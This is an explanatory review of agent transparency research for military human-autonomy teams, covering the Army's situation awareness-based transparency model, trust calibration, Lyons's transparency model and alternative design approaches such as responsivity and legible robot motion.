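# Agent Transparency Displays for Military Autonomous Teammates

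## Why operators need to see what an autonomous teammate is doing

Agent transparency is the extent to which an interface lets a person understand an autonomous agent's intent, reasoning and performance, and the results it predicts. An agent here is software or a robot that pursues goals with some independence and either acts or recommends actions to a person. The US Army Research Laboratory has done much of the military research on transparency, largely with people who direct unmanned vehicles in simulated missions.

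An operator guarding a base with several unmanned aircraft, ground vehicles and boats might receive a report of a possible intruder near the fence. A planning agent compares the vehicles' positions and speeds and recommends sending a ground vehicle the long way round, because its map still lists the short road as closed. The operator heard from a patrol ten minutes ago that the road is open. If the screen shows only the recommended route, the operator cannot tell that the agent chose it because of the closure, and may well approve a plan that gets the vehicle there late. Showing the closure as a reason lets the operator spot the outdated information and ask for a new plan.

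Jessie Chen, a research psychologist at the laboratory, and her co-workers give an abstract version of this case in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018). In their example, an agent plans around constraints x, y and z, but the operator knows from intelligence reports the agent never received that z is irrelevant. If the display doesn't show the agent's reasons, the operator may not realise that the plan is worse than it needs to be.

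An agent sometimes has better information than its operator. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) describes an agent that passes over the vehicle closest to a target because that vehicle lacks the equipment for the task. An operator who sees only distances would think the recommendation was a mistake. A useful display therefore has to help operators overrule bad plans and accept good ones, and a design that does one may not do the other.

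### Supervisory control, tools and teammates

The operator at the base sets goals, watches progress and steps in when something goes wrong, while machines handle the moment-to-moment work. Human-factors researchers call this supervisory control, and it allows one person to run several vehicles. *Human-Agent Teaming For Effective Multirobot Management* covers an Army research programme on such arrangements, including one in which a single operator controls multiple vehicles through one agent. The laboratory's RoboLeader is a planning agent that fills this role between an operator and a team of robots. In earlier studies, it reduced operators' perceived workload and improved their performance.

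Autonomous agents vary in how much they do unprompted. Some only report critical information or ask for clarification, while others take over a task under conditions people have set in advance, such as when the operator is overloaded or too slow to react. In military settings, the human usually keeps final authority. In the approach described in the U.S. Air Force's *Autonomous Horizons* (2015), airmen choose when to invoke autonomy based on their trust in it, their ability to verify its operations and the risk involved. Automatic takeover is reserved for limited cases, such as very short timelines or imminent loss of life.

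People who supervise an automated process are known to be bad at suddenly taking control when it runs into trouble while they are busy with something else. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Secretary of Defense, called this the out-of-the-loop problem in its *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) and listed explanation by the machine among the possible remedies. An operator with final authority can make little use of it without being able to work out, in the seconds available, what the agent was trying to do.

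The problem is milder with tools. Someone who understands a winch can predict what it will do, because it doesn't choose how to do its job. The Autonomous Squad Member, a robotic mule that carries supplies for an infantry squad in Army simulations, selects its own actions, such as moving forward, going around an obstacle or seeking cover. Its software bases each choice on the robot's surroundings, its remaining resources, the outcomes of its past actions and the apparent state of the soldiers around it. *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015), a Pentagon briefing, described early work on software that would let the robot select new goals in situations nobody had anticipated. A soldier who sees such a robot halt cannot tell why from its controls.

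Researchers call these agents teammates, a term that can overstate their role. *AI-Driven Human-Autonomy Teaming in Tactical Operations* (2024) defines the relationship as one in which humans delegate tasks and keep overall control of the mission, which makes the agent sound more like a subordinate than a peer. The Defense Science Board went further, arguing that in some sense "there is no completely autonomous behavior" because all acts of war must follow policy. In the Army experiments, a teammate is generally an agent with a narrow job, working alongside a person who makes the final decisions. People who work with it still have to anticipate what it will do next, as they would with a human colleague.

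### Situation awareness

Mica Endsley, an engineer and former chief scientist of the US Air Force, developed the theory behind most of these displays. Endsley's 1995 account describes situation awareness as a person's state of knowledge about a changing environment, reached in three stages: perceiving the relevant elements, comprehending what they mean together, and projecting what will happen to them in the near future. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) still uses this definition.

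For an operator guarding the base, perception means noticing that a ground vehicle has stopped by the north gate. Comprehension means recognising that it is blocked and cannot follow its planned route. Projection means predicting that the intruder will now reach the fence before the vehicle does. Each stage depends on the one before, so an operator who misses the stopped vehicle will also misjudge the outcome.

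An agent gives the operator one more thing to keep track of. Endsley's *Supporting Human-AI Teaming* distinguishes awareness of the task, of the agent, and of the teamwork between them. An operator may know where every vehicle is and not know what the agent will propose next. Chen and colleagues therefore used Endsley's stages of situation awareness as a template for the situation awareness-based agent transparency (SAT) model, which sorts what an agent should display into its current state and plan, its reasons, and the outcomes it predicts.

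The SAT levels resemble Endsley's stages, but they describe what a screen contains rather than what a person knows. An operator can overlook or misunderstand a forecast on the display, so an experiment has to check what people took in.

### Trust, reliance and the ways they go wrong

A display should not be judged by whether it increases people's trust in the agent, because people do not always rely on an agent they trust. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, treats reliance as a behaviour and defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Beliefs about the agent shape this attitude, which shapes the intention to rely on the agent, but people act on that intention only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an agent and still not use it because engaging it takes longer than doing the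 job by hand. Workload and self-confidence also affect the choice. Other researchers define trust as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable, so two studies that both report higher trust may have measured different things.

Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the agent can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the agent's capability, and distrust is trust that falls short of it. Lee and See also describe resolution, which is how sharply trust responds to changes in capability. An operator who trusts a route planner almost equally in clear weather and in a dust storm that blinds its sensors has poor resolution. More transparency should therefore sometimes reduce trust. Chen and colleagues state that an operator who learns more about an unreliable agent should trust it less.

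The goal is calibrated reliance, which means using the agent's output when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Trusting the agent the right amount on average does not guarantee this, because an operator who knows that an agent's plans are right eight times in ten still does not know which ones are wrong. To identify those, the operator needs information about each plan, which is the best argument for showing the agent's reasons and predictions as well as its track record.

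Operators can err by relying on automation inappropriately or by rejecting its capabilities. Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley introduced the terms misuse and disuse for these errors in 1997. In experiments with an advising agent, researchers use the terms more narrowly. Misuse is accepting incorrect advice, as when the base operator approves the long route although the road is open. Disuse is rejecting correct advice, as when an operator sends the nearest vehicle against the agent's recommendation and the vehicle arrives with the wrong equipment.

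Automation bias is the habit of deferring to a system without checking it, which leads to misuse. In a simulated task with RoboLeader, participants became complacent in this way when the agent ran at a high level of autonomy. The resulting mistakes include errors of omission, where an operator misses a problem because no alert appeared, and errors of commission, where an operator follows the system despite signs that it is wrong. High workload and inexperience encourage the habit. High reliability does too, which is a problem for designers, because an operator who has seen an agent succeed many times has little reason to check its next plan.

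Civilian history has examples of both failures. Lee and See describe how the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned and the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and so undermined the benefits the machines could have brought. Lee and See also caution that people often rely on automation to varying degrees. Scoring each decision as acceptance or rejection makes the subject manageable, but it misses the operator who accepts a plan and then watches it closely.

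### Why the Defense Department took up the problem

The Pentagon's interest grew out of a wish to use more autonomy. The Defense Science Board's *Role of Autonomy in Department of Defense (DoD) Systems* (2012) came from a task force charged with finding new uses for autonomous systems and ways to overcome the obstacles to them. A year later, the department chose seven projects from more than 50 submissions for its Autonomy Research Pilot Initiative, according to *Cost-saving Pilot Programs to Support Warfighter Autonomy* (Cronk, 2013). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *cost saving advancements in autonomous technology* put the expected cost at about $45 million over three years, or roughly $2 million per project per year.

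Two of the seven projects, the Autonomous Squad Member and IMPACT, produced much of the Army's evidence on transparency. IMPACT developed an interface that let one operator direct several kinds of unmanned vehicle in base-security missions, either by calling a ready-made "play" or by taking manual control. Bornstein listed calibrated trust among the department's technical goals. The funding was for research prototypes, and Bornstein placed the seven projects at about levels 3 to 5 on the nine-level technology readiness scale, where level 9 is a system proven in operation.

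The 2016 study then set out why trust is harder to establish in military use. Commercial systems mostly do repetitive work in benign settings. Military systems operate in places that nobody has arranged for their convenience, against opponents who try to deceive or destroy them. The Defense Science Board identified six barriers to trust:

- Machines sense and reason differently from people, so an agent may be working from different assumptions about the battlefield than its human teammates.
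- Machines are often poor at detecting trouble in themselves or their surroundings, such as false GPS signals or conditions outside their design limits.
- People have difficulty observing what a system is doing, predicting its next step, intervening in time and reconstructing its reasoning afterwards.
- Human and machine may lack a mutual understanding of their common goals. In some airliner accidents of the 1990s, the crew had one goal, such as staying on the approach path, while the flight computer had another, such as abandoning the landing.
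- Conventional interfaces, such as point-and-click, slow communication when time is short.
- Systems that learn change after testing, and so outgrow the tests that cleared them for use.

Better displays help most directly with observation, prediction, goals and communication. They help much less when a machine fails to detect its own faults. An agent that has accepted a false GPS signal will display the wrong position clearly and without a warning, and that clarity may make matters worse.

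The Army Research Laboratory published the SAT model in April 2014, with the Initiative as sponsor, two years before the Board's study appeared. The laboratory's *Army scientists improve human-agent teaming by making AI agents more transparent* (2018) therefore has the order wrong when it presents the model as a response to the Board's barriers. The study is better read as high-level endorsement of a concern the department was already funding work on.

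### What the evidence has to answer

In the same 2018 statement, the laboratory said that operators in the IMPACT experiments were better at accepting correct plans and rejecting incorrect ones when the agent was more transparent. It also said that the squad-robot studies found benefits without extra perceived workload. These results come from the group that devised the model, and they leave three questions open.

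An increase in accepted plans is not enough to show that a display improves reliance. If an agent is right 80 times in 100, an operator who approves everything will make 80 correct decisions and catch none of the 20 errors. A display that only made operators more likely to agree would therefore score well on any measure that counted only how often they accepted correct advice.

More information means more to read, and Chen and colleagues expected workload to rise with it unless the agent took over some of the operator's calculations or the designers combined the information into simpler graphics. Early results conflicted. According to *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, Tove Helldin and colleagues found in 2014 that information about sensor accuracy and uncertainty helped people classify targets but slowed their decisions and raised their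 workload. Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, found gains in performance and trust without slower decisions or higher workload.

It is unclear whether the result holds outside the laboratory. Participants in the study by Mercado and colleagues played the role of a vehicle operator, with no crew to answer to and no enemy feeding false data to their sensors. The Army is already moving autonomy into ordinary units. Army Times reports in *Army picks 3 startups to fast-track self-driving squad vehicle* that the Army is adapting commercial self-driving technology for its infantry squad vehicle.

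## The situation awareness-based agent transparency model

In their 2014 report, Chen and colleagues define agent transparency as how well an interface helps an operator comprehend an agent's "intent, performance, future plans, and reasoning process". By this definition, a planning program with published code is not transparent if the operator sees only a recommended route, nor is a display that lists every variable in a form nobody can follow.

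*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, instead defines transparency as the operator's awareness of the agent's behaviour, reliability and intention. Under this definition, a display that informs nobody is not transparent, so no experiment could find that transparency failed to improve awareness. The Army definition partly shares this problem because it also mentions comprehension, but in practice Army researchers label a display by what it contains and then measure what people understood.

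### What belongs at each level

The SAT model divides that content into three levels. In *Transparent Communications for Effective Human-Autonomy Teaming*, Chen (2021) gave each level a plain question. The table lists these questions beside each level's contents from the 2014 report.

| Level | The operator's question | What the display covers |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | What is going on, and what is the agent trying to achieve? | Current goal, intentions, proposed actions, progress, performance and status |
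| Level 2 | Why is the agent doing it? | Reasoning, limits on resources, constraints and affordances, feasibility, risk, trade-offs between alternatives |
| Level 3 | What should the operator expect to happen? | Predicted results, likelihood of success or failure, likelihood of error, uncertainty about the predictions |

An affordance is a feature of the vehicle or its surroundings that makes an action easier, such as a clear line of sight. The original model includes uncertainty about predictions in Level 3, but some later experiments add it separately, in a condition labelled +U.

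The boundaries between levels are less clear than they appear in the table. The 2014 report lists an agent's past performance under both Level 2 and Level 3. It puts the age of a weather report in Level 3, because old data may make a plan unreliable. Yet *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* classifies the age of a fog report in experiments with RoboLeader as extra reasoning, which is Level 2. *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* (2025) keeps three levels but moves goals to Level 2 and planned actions to Level 3. Two studies that both added "Level 2" may therefore have shown people different information, and the only way to know is to check what was on the screen.

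### A resupply robot changes its route

Suppose a robot is carrying water and ammunition to a squad that expects it at a river crossing by 14:00. Halfway there, it turns off the main road onto a longer track, because a drone has reported armed figures near a bridge ahead. A display that follows the model could show the squad leader this:

- Level 1: Heading for the crossing. Leaving the main road for the east track. Battery at 60 per cent, load secure.
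- Level 2: Possible ambush at the bridge, reported 25 minutes ago. Avoiding threats currently outranks arriving on time. The west track is too steep for this load. No information about cover along the east track.
- Level 3: Expected arrival 14:20, with the battery at 35 per cent. Safe arrival likely, but the position of the threat is uncertain to within 200 metres.

With Level 1 alone, the leader sees the robot leave the road and could easily mistake this for a navigation fault. Level 2 gives a reason that the leader can check. If the figures at the bridge are friendly engineers, the detour is pointless and the leader can send the robot back to the road. Level 3 shows the twenty-minute delay, which may not matter to a squad resting in cover, but a squad about to move would need a new meeting point.

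The line about missing information follows a suggestion in the 2014 report. Chen and colleagues wanted the squad robot to notify its operator when it lacked needed data, such as where the terrain would protect it from enemy fire. They put these gaps at Level 2, along with the reasoning that the gaps affect.

### Where the levels came from

The model borrows from three bodies of work. It takes from Endsley the idea that designers can list what a person must know to be aware of a situation. Chen and colleagues applied that idea to the agent itself. Level 1 supports the operator's perception of what the agent is doing, Level 2 supports comprehension and Level 3 supports projection. *Issues in Human‒Agent Communication* (Barnes, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2019) describes the model's purpose as letting operators compare the agent's picture of the world with their own. The squad leader makes this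 comparison when reading that the robot has classed the engineers as a threat.

The beliefs-desires-intentions (BDI) framework, which Rao and Georgeff set out in 1995, provides terms for describing what goes on inside the agent. *Observable and Attention-Directing BDI Agents for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2021) defines beliefs as what the agent knows, desires as what it wants to bring about, and intentions as the desires it is currently acting on. Such an agent updates its beliefs from its sensors, messages and its own inferences, then selects a goal and carries out a plan. The resupply robot has a belief about armed figures at the bridge, a desire to deliver its load intact, and an intention to reach the crossing by the east track. These terms name parts of a program and don't imply that the robot has a mind.

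Desires and intentions correspond closely to the goals and plans of Level 1, and beliefs supply much of the explanation at Level 2. The mapping is easiest to make when engineers have built the agent with explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. A route planner that only minimises a cost function has no separate belief or desire to display, so its designers must decide what counts as its reason for choosing a route.

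The third source is John Lee's account of trust in automation, which holds that operators need to know a system's purpose, process and performance before they can trust it. Chen and colleagues illustrate these with an unmanned vehicle. Its purpose might be to detect threats along a route. To understand its process, the operator would need to know whether the software only monitors an area or also identifies threats within a certain distance. To understand its performance, the operator would need to know that the vehicle is unreliable in some terrain but marks threats accurately with a laser pointer. In 2012 Lee proposed that displays should show all three, along with their history, simply enough not to overwhelm the operator.

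The 2014 report puts purpose, process and performance all at Level 1, rather than one at each level. They appear there as the agent's current goal, its planning and progress, and its current performance. Reliability reappears at Level 3. In Lee and See's account, as Bhaskara summarises it, purpose concerned whether people were using the automation as its designer intended, whereas at Level 1 it means the goal the agent is pursuing now. An operator of a robot that selects its own goals may know the designer's purpose and still be wrong about the current goal.

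### Levels that need not come in order

The SAT levels do not build on each other as Endsley's stages do. Chen and colleagues call them "simply different aspects" of transparency and say that a display may not need all three. In an urgent decision, they suggest, the operator may need only the agent's proposed action (Level 1) and its projected outcome (Level 3). A squad leader under fire might decide based only on the new route and the arrival time.

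The example is plausible, but without Level 2 the leader would see that the robot was going to be late and have no way to find out that it was avoiding friendly troops. Leaving out the reasons makes most sense when the operator would have no time to check them.

Nobody had tested the example when Bhaskara reviewed the field in 2017. Experimenters had usually added the levels cumulatively, comparing Level 1 with Levels 1 and 2, and then with all three. This design can show whether predictions help people who already have the agent's reasons, but not whether predictions would help as much without those reasons.

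Stacking the levels also encouraged researchers to treat transparency as a single quantity that a display could have more or less of. To compare five studies, Bhaskara had to sort their conditions into low, medium, high and very high transparency. "High" covered predicted outcomes in some of the studies, uncertainty in one, and the age of a report in another. A result for "high transparency" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which of these the participants saw.

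### From display to performance

The model assumes that suitable information on the display makes the agent more transparent, so the operator comes to understand what the agent can and cannot do. It also assumes that this understanding calibrates the operator's trust, which leads to better decisions about when to rely on the agent and so improves performance.

Chen and colleagues use the step involving trust to predict that transparency should lower trust in an unreliable agent. If the resupply robot's threat reports are often hours old, a display that shows their age should make the squad leader more sceptical of its detours. A fall in trust ratings after this information is added would not be a reason to remove it.

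*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, published by the same research group in 2018, holds that transparency can raise trust in less reliable autonomy, because operators come to trust the agent to know its own limits. This seems to conflict with the group's other claim, but both could be true if they concern different kinds of trust. A leader might trust the robot's routes less but its warnings more. A single trust score combines both kinds, so almost any result can seem to support the model. To tell whether the trust was well placed, researchers would need to count the leader's decisions separately for good and bad routes.

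Trust ratings have not fallen as expected. According to Barnes and colleagues, they stayed level or rose in the Army experiments as the displays showed more information. One possible reason is that the displays in those experiments deserved trust. Bhaskara notes that in the study by Mercado and colleagues, the agent sometimes recommended the wrong plan, but the information supporting its recommendations was always accurate. There is also some evidence against the prediction, since Chen reports a later Australian finding that Level 3 information may lead people to overtrust an unreliable agent.

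Rejecting a bad plan also doesn't guarantee a better one. The 2014 report sorts operators' decisions into five outcomes. Four are the combinations of accepting or overriding an agent that is right or wrong. In the fifth, the operator overrides an agent that is wrong but makes the wrong adjustment. The squad leader might correctly reject the east track and then send the robot down a flooded road. This error cannot occur in experiments that offer participants only two plans, one of them correct, because rejecting the wrong plan selects the right one.

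Bhaskara found that the steps between display and decision were largely untested in 2017. None of the five studies in the review had checked whether transparency gave operators a more accurate mental model of the agent, meaning their working idea of how it behaves and why. Only one had measured situation awareness, and its participants monitored the squad robot and answered questions about it but did not choose between plans. Three others scored whether people accepted or rejected an agent's advice but did not measure situation awareness, so no single study had followed the effect of a display through a person's understanding to a decision. Bhaskara also thought it an open question whether time pressure or extra workload would weaken any benefit.

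This matters because people can make better decisions without understanding the agent better. Participants might learn that a small wedge on a chart usually goes with a bad plan and reject any plan that has one. Their scores would improve, but the rule would stop working once the agent failed in a way the chart didn't show.

### The 2018 revision

The 2014 model describes only what a display should contain at one moment, and the experiments had the same limitation. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that they tested static decisions, in which no trial depended on the one before. The original report also called for directability, meaning that operators should be able to change the agent's assumptions, but none of the model's three levels included operator input.

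Chen and her co-workers addressed both problems in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*. Their dynamic SAT model keeps the three kinds of content, now called goals and actions, reasoning, and projections, and describes how each affects the others. In the feed-forward direction, a new plan changes which constraints matter and which outcomes are possible, and any change in reasoning alters the predictions. In the feedback direction, experience changes the agent's reasoning, new reasoning may lead to a different plan, and a failed prediction makes the agent plan again.

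They illustrate this with an autonomous vehicle that has to visit a tree and a sign. The vehicle selects the tree first. Its predictions now cover reaching the tree but not the sign, and it considers only the constraints on that trip. When it meets an obstruction, it revises its predictions. After reaching the tree, it uses what it has learned to plan a route to the sign that avoids the obstruction. It predicts that it will arrive, but gets stuck in a mud puddle. Because its position no longer matches its prediction, it adopts the new goal of getting out, which changes its reasoning and predictions again.

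The three parts of the display have to change together. If the resupply robot gets stuck on the east track while the screen still shows the ambush as the reason for its position and 14:20 as its arrival time, the leader will misunderstand what is happening because of information that was correct ten minutes earlier. Designers still choose separately what to show at each level, even though the underlying states are connected.

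The second change gives the operator a "privileged loop" for influencing the agent, whose decisions are also affected by terrain and enemy activity. The operator can step in at any time to change the plan, question the reasoning or supply information about the likely outcome. Barnes and colleagues give the example of an agent that has sent a ground robot to watch a bridge. The robot falls behind schedule just as the task becomes more urgent. The operator can give timeliness more weight and let the agent produce a new plan, or suggest sending a drone and let the agent work out the implications. In either case, the operator and agent exchange information, with the operator as the senior partner.

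To take part in such an exchange, the agent also needs to know what the human intends. The revised model therefore adds to the display the agent's understanding of its teammate and a list of which tasks belong to the human, which to the agent and which to both. This division of labour draws on Joseph Lyons's account of transparency. The resupply robot's screen might show that the robot is responsible for navigation, the leader for confirming the threat, and both for choosing the meeting point. It might also show that the robot has classed the squad as halted. If the squad had started moving, the leader would see the error and could correct it before the robot drove to an empty crossing.

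### Tests of the revised model and later versions

Chen and her co-workers suggested that two-way communication could also prevent information overload, because operators could specify what they needed. However, communication takes attention. *Transparency and Communication Patterns in Human-Robot Teaming* (Lakhmani, 2019) described the dynamic model as untested and tested parts of it with 40 participants. A simulated robot searched a building while the participant watched the surrounding area and reported people and vehicles. The display showed the robot's decision-making, either alone or with its predictions about the participant's decision-making. The robot only supplied information in half of the conditions and also asked questions in the other half.

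Participants found the robot more likeable, animate and intelligent when it asked questions, but they missed more targets. Answering the robot also reduced the number of correct identifications, though only when the display did not show the robot's predictions about the participant. These results give some support to showing the agent's understanding of its teammate, but none to the idea that more conversation is better in itself. Lakhmani notes that a continuous exchange was not yet feasible, so the study tested occasional questions from a robot rather than the full dialogue described in the model.

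Wright, Lakhmani and colleagues (2022) tested a more structured exchange in a later Army experiment, *Bidirectional Communications in Human–Agent Teaming*, in which 32 participants worked with a robot on a similar search. One panel showed the robot's goal, priority and projected loss, and a second showed its understanding of the human's. When the robot spotted someone, it asked whether its assessment of the person was accurate, and participants who answered no could choose an explanation from a list. The researchers compared directive and non-directive communication styles and found that the amount of work participants had to do affected their performance more than the style did. Because both styles involved dialogue, the experiment could not show whether dialogue is better than a one-way display.

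Wright and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Fong and co-workers in which a human and a robot could question each other while the human guided the robot through a congested area. Most participants answered the robot's questions, but none asked it anything. They thought they could tell its state from its performance, but interviews revealed that they had misunderstood how it worked. The operators who most need to question an agent may therefore not realise that they have anything to ask.

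The three levels remained in use after these experiments. In July 2021 Chen cited the 2018 revision but presented the original three levels and the 2014 definition, slightly reworded. The 2022 report also uses the three levels. Among the open problems, Chen listed systems that keep learning after people start using them, and asked how a display should convey their new capabilities. For example, a resupply robot that had learned to ford shallow streams since its last mission might propose a route through one. Its squad would see the route at Level 1 but would probably reject it, remembering that the robot could not ford streams before.

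## Other definitions of transparency

A year before the SAT model appeared, Lyons (2013), of the Air Force Office of Scientific Research, proposed a broader account in *Being Transparent about Transparency*. Lyons objected that earlier work had reduced transparency to explanations of odd behaviour, reliability figures and accounts of how a system analyses data, and had treated each separately.

Lyons's model has six parts. Four cover what a robot should convey about itself and its environment, which Lyons calls robot-to-human transparency. Most of the examples come from a search-and-rescue mission.

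- The intentional model covers why the robot exists and the broad rules it follows in dealing with people. If it can override a human order, its users should know that, and know when and why it would do so.
- The task model covers the robot's current goal, progress, abilities and errors. A drone that hovers in one spot looks stuck unless the operator knows it is checking a victim for signs of life. If its sensors work poorly in mountains, the operator can send a search party instead.
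- The analytical model covers how the robot reaches decisions. An operator who knows that it combines satellite images with ground sensors can take over navigation on learning that someone has compromised the sensors.
- The environment model covers terrain, weather, threats and time pressure as the robot perceives them. A drone that climbs to avoid hostile forces might report that its sensors work less well at that height.

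The other two parts, which Lyons calls robot-of-human transparency, concern people. The teamwork model covers who is responsible for which task and how much autonomy the robot currently has. The human state model covers the person's workload, emotions and physical condition. A robot that detected an overloaded operator might offer to take on more work, or take control outright if fatigue made the operator unsafe. If the robot mistook a quiet operator for an exhausted one, it could take control from someone who was coping, so the operator needs to see the robot's estimate of their state and be able to correct it.

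Much of this overlaps with the SAT levels, but Lyons has no separate category for predictions and includes knowledge that hardly changes during a mission, such as the robot's purpose and its method of analysis. Lyons therefore considers training as well as the interface. Lyons also warns that novices who spend only a short time with a robot lack this background, and might rely on the robot quite differently if they had it. A display that helps student volunteers may therefore give a trained crew no new information.

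### Seeing into and seeing through

Engineers also use "transparent" in nearly the opposite sense. In remote operation, a transparent interface is so well made that operators stop noticing it and feel they are working directly on the task. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) calls this "seeing-through" transparency. It contrasts this with "seeing-into" transparency, which makes the workings of the automation visible and for which it prefers the 1970s term "apparency". *A Review of Transparency (seeing-into) Models* (Rajabiyazdi and Jamieson, 2020) uses the same distinction and compares four models that guide researchers on what to disclose, how and when. The SAT model and Lyons's model both concern seeing-into transparency.

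Choosing the wrong kind of transparency can be dangerous. Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines mounted further forward, which made it easier for pilots to climb too steeply. To make the aircraft handle like older 737s, Boeing added software that silently pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated too steep an angle. In two fatal crashes, a faulty sensor triggered the software, and the pilots fought a system they could not identify. Boeing had left the software out of the transition training and the crew manual. Skraaning and colleagues interpret this as seeing-through design applied to a function that its designers wrongly presumed would never need human intervention.

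They do not conclude that designers should show everything. Electronic stability control in cars corrects for lost traction without informing the driver, and it saves thousands of lives a year. They found no established guidance for choosing between showing what a system does and hiding it. A sensible test is whether the operator may ever have to step in. By that test, a resupply robot can correct wheel slip without informing the operator, but it should show why if it leaves the road.

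In *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, Skraaning and Jamieson (2019) treat seeing-into transparency as a design principle, under which the interface should make the automation's responsibilities, capabilities, goals, activities, inner workings, performance and effects observable. An interface can follow this principle without helping anyone, so its benefits have to be shown by experiment. In nuclear control-room experiments, they found benefits when automation ran individual components, but not when it carried out procedures. They cautioned against assuming that the principle extends to agents.

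### During the event or afterwards

The National Academies' 2022 report defines transparency as providing "a real-time understanding of the actions of the AI system". Endsley distinguishes this from explainability, which concerns the logic and factors that led to a past action or recommendation.

The difference is partly timing. An operator facing an intruder needs to know immediately that the planning agent believes a road is closed. An account after the shift of how the agent weighs closures against distance comes too late for that intruder, though it may teach the operator to check for closures next time. The agent's reasons count as transparency only if the operator gets them in time to affect the decision. If the operator has to open two menus and read a paragraph to find the closure, the display in practice provides only an explanation for later.

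According to Skraaning and colleagues, some machine-learning researchers reserve "transparent" for models that are interpretable as built, and use "post hoc explanation" for techniques that make sense of opaque ones. "Post hoc" here means after engineers have built the model, not after the event. Such an explanation can reach the operator before the decision, and would then also be transparency in Endsley's sense.

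### Responding to the person

All these accounts treat the operator's problem as a shortage of information. In *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, Chiou and Jessica Lee (not the John Lee whose account of trust informed the SAT model) argue that more information will not be enough. In complex tasks, people and machines never have quite the same information, communication cannot remove all uncertainty, and someone still has to make a difficult decision. More disclosure can also make matters worse, because people with too much to read may leave the work to the machine and stop feeling responsible for it.

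They propose judging machines by responsivity, which is the ability to anticipate and provide useful responses in varied situations. Under their five working criteria, a machine should:

- have the resources its task requires, and report promptly when it lacks them
- anticipate the person's needs and notice when the person misses a signal
- make clear which tasks belong to whom
- monitor changes in its surroundings
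- put shared goals first, even when they conflict with the operator's own

The last criterion means that a responsive machine may side with the commander against the operator, so responsivity is not the same as obedience.

Chiou and Lee make a good case that disclosure is not enough, but they have no evidence yet that responsivity would achieve more. They had grouped 15 items into the five criteria and were checking them against published studies, but had not yet run their planned trial with human participants. Several of the criteria, such as reporting limitations and showing who does what, also depend on disclosure. Responding to people has drawbacks too. Chiou and Lee note that a fast response at the wrong moment is an interruption, and participants in Lakhmani's experiment missed more targets when the robot asked them questions.

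### Motion that people can read

On another view, a robot can be transparent without a screen if its motion reveals its intentions. In 2013, Anca Dragan and co-workers distinguished legible motion, which lets an observer quickly work out the goal, from predictable motion, which is what an observer who already knows the goal would expect. A robot arm reaching for one of two neighbouring bottles moves predictably if it goes straight there, but more legibly if it swings out away from the other bottle, because the observer can then rule that bottle out early.

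Making behaviour readable takes effort and expertise. To automate that work, *Making Robot Behaviors Automatically Transparent* (Walker, 2025) proposes separating the design of a behaviour from its transparent execution.

Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, studied a robot arm that predicts which object a person is steering towards and helps to reach it. The arm's path may not reveal the prediction, so the person cannot tell whether a correction is needed. In a study with 25 participants, displaying or speaking the prediction improved alignment between the robot's goal and the user's and reduced corrections. Also communicating the robot's confidence in the alternatives did not consistently improve alignment or trust.

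Preferences depended on the task. For stocking shelves, 52 per cent of participants liked the full visual display best. For sorting recycling on a cluttered table, only 16 per cent did, and 48 per cent chose a single box around the robot's current guess.

A soldier walking beside a supply robot might work out its direction faster from its motion than from a screen, but an operator at a control station may see only an icon on a map. A path that exaggerates the robot's direction takes longer, and an enemy could read it too. No one could tell from a turn off the road that the robot was responding to an ambush report 25 minutes old.

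### Where the definitions disagree

Definitions differ on whether transparency belongs to the interface or to the operator. *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* treats it as a property that designers control, and separates it from the operator's awareness, which also depends on timing, attention and the demands of the task. Bhaskara and the National Academies define it as the operator's awareness or understanding. By their definitions, a good training course would make a robot more transparent without any change to the screen, whereas if transparency belongs to the interface, the course would only make the operator better at using it.

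The definitions also differ on whether transparency comes in amounts or in kinds. Lyons's six parts are kinds of information, so no amount of weather data would make up for failing to tell users that a robot may override their orders. The SAT levels are also kinds, although experimenters have usually added each level to the ones before it. In Belsare and colleagues' study, the display that showed every candidate object gave more information than the one that showed a single box, but for many participants the single box already showed what they needed.

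Definitions of transparency also differ in the direction of communication. Legible motion and most displays send information from the machine to the person. Lyons and Havig's 2014 follow-up to Lyons's model describes the aim as shared awareness and shared intent, which suggests an exchange. However, a robot could satisfy much of Lyons's model by reporting its estimate of the operator's workload without ever accepting a correction. Responsivity requires the machine to change its behavior in response to the person's needs. The 2018 revision of the SAT model comes closer to this because it lets the operator alter the agent's plan and assumptions.

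### Two designs for one screen

These differences affect what a designer builds. Suppose the resupply robot has left the main road because of the reported ambush and will reach the squad at 14:20, twenty minutes late. The squad leader is directing soldiers and can spare only a few seconds for the screen.

A designer who follows the seeing-into principle would show everything the three SAT levels cover, from the robot's goal and reasons to its predicted arrival. The leader could look up any of this information, and the layout would stay the same whether or not the leader was busy.

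A designer who follows Chiou and Lee would start with what the leader needs at that moment. The screen might show only the new arrival time and a question about whether the figures at the bridge are friendly, with buttons for yes, no and don't know. The battery level would appear only if it threatened the delivery. If the squad began to move, the robot would suggest a new meeting point.

The short screen helps a leader who has no time to read the full one, but it fails if the robot asks about the wrong thing. Suppose the robot rejected the west track because of an outdated map, and the leader knows that engineers have since levelled the slope. The leader could spot the mistake on the full screen, but the robot would not ask about the slope, because nothing in its data suggests a problem. A responsive display therefore still needs a quick way to reach the rest of the agent's reasons.

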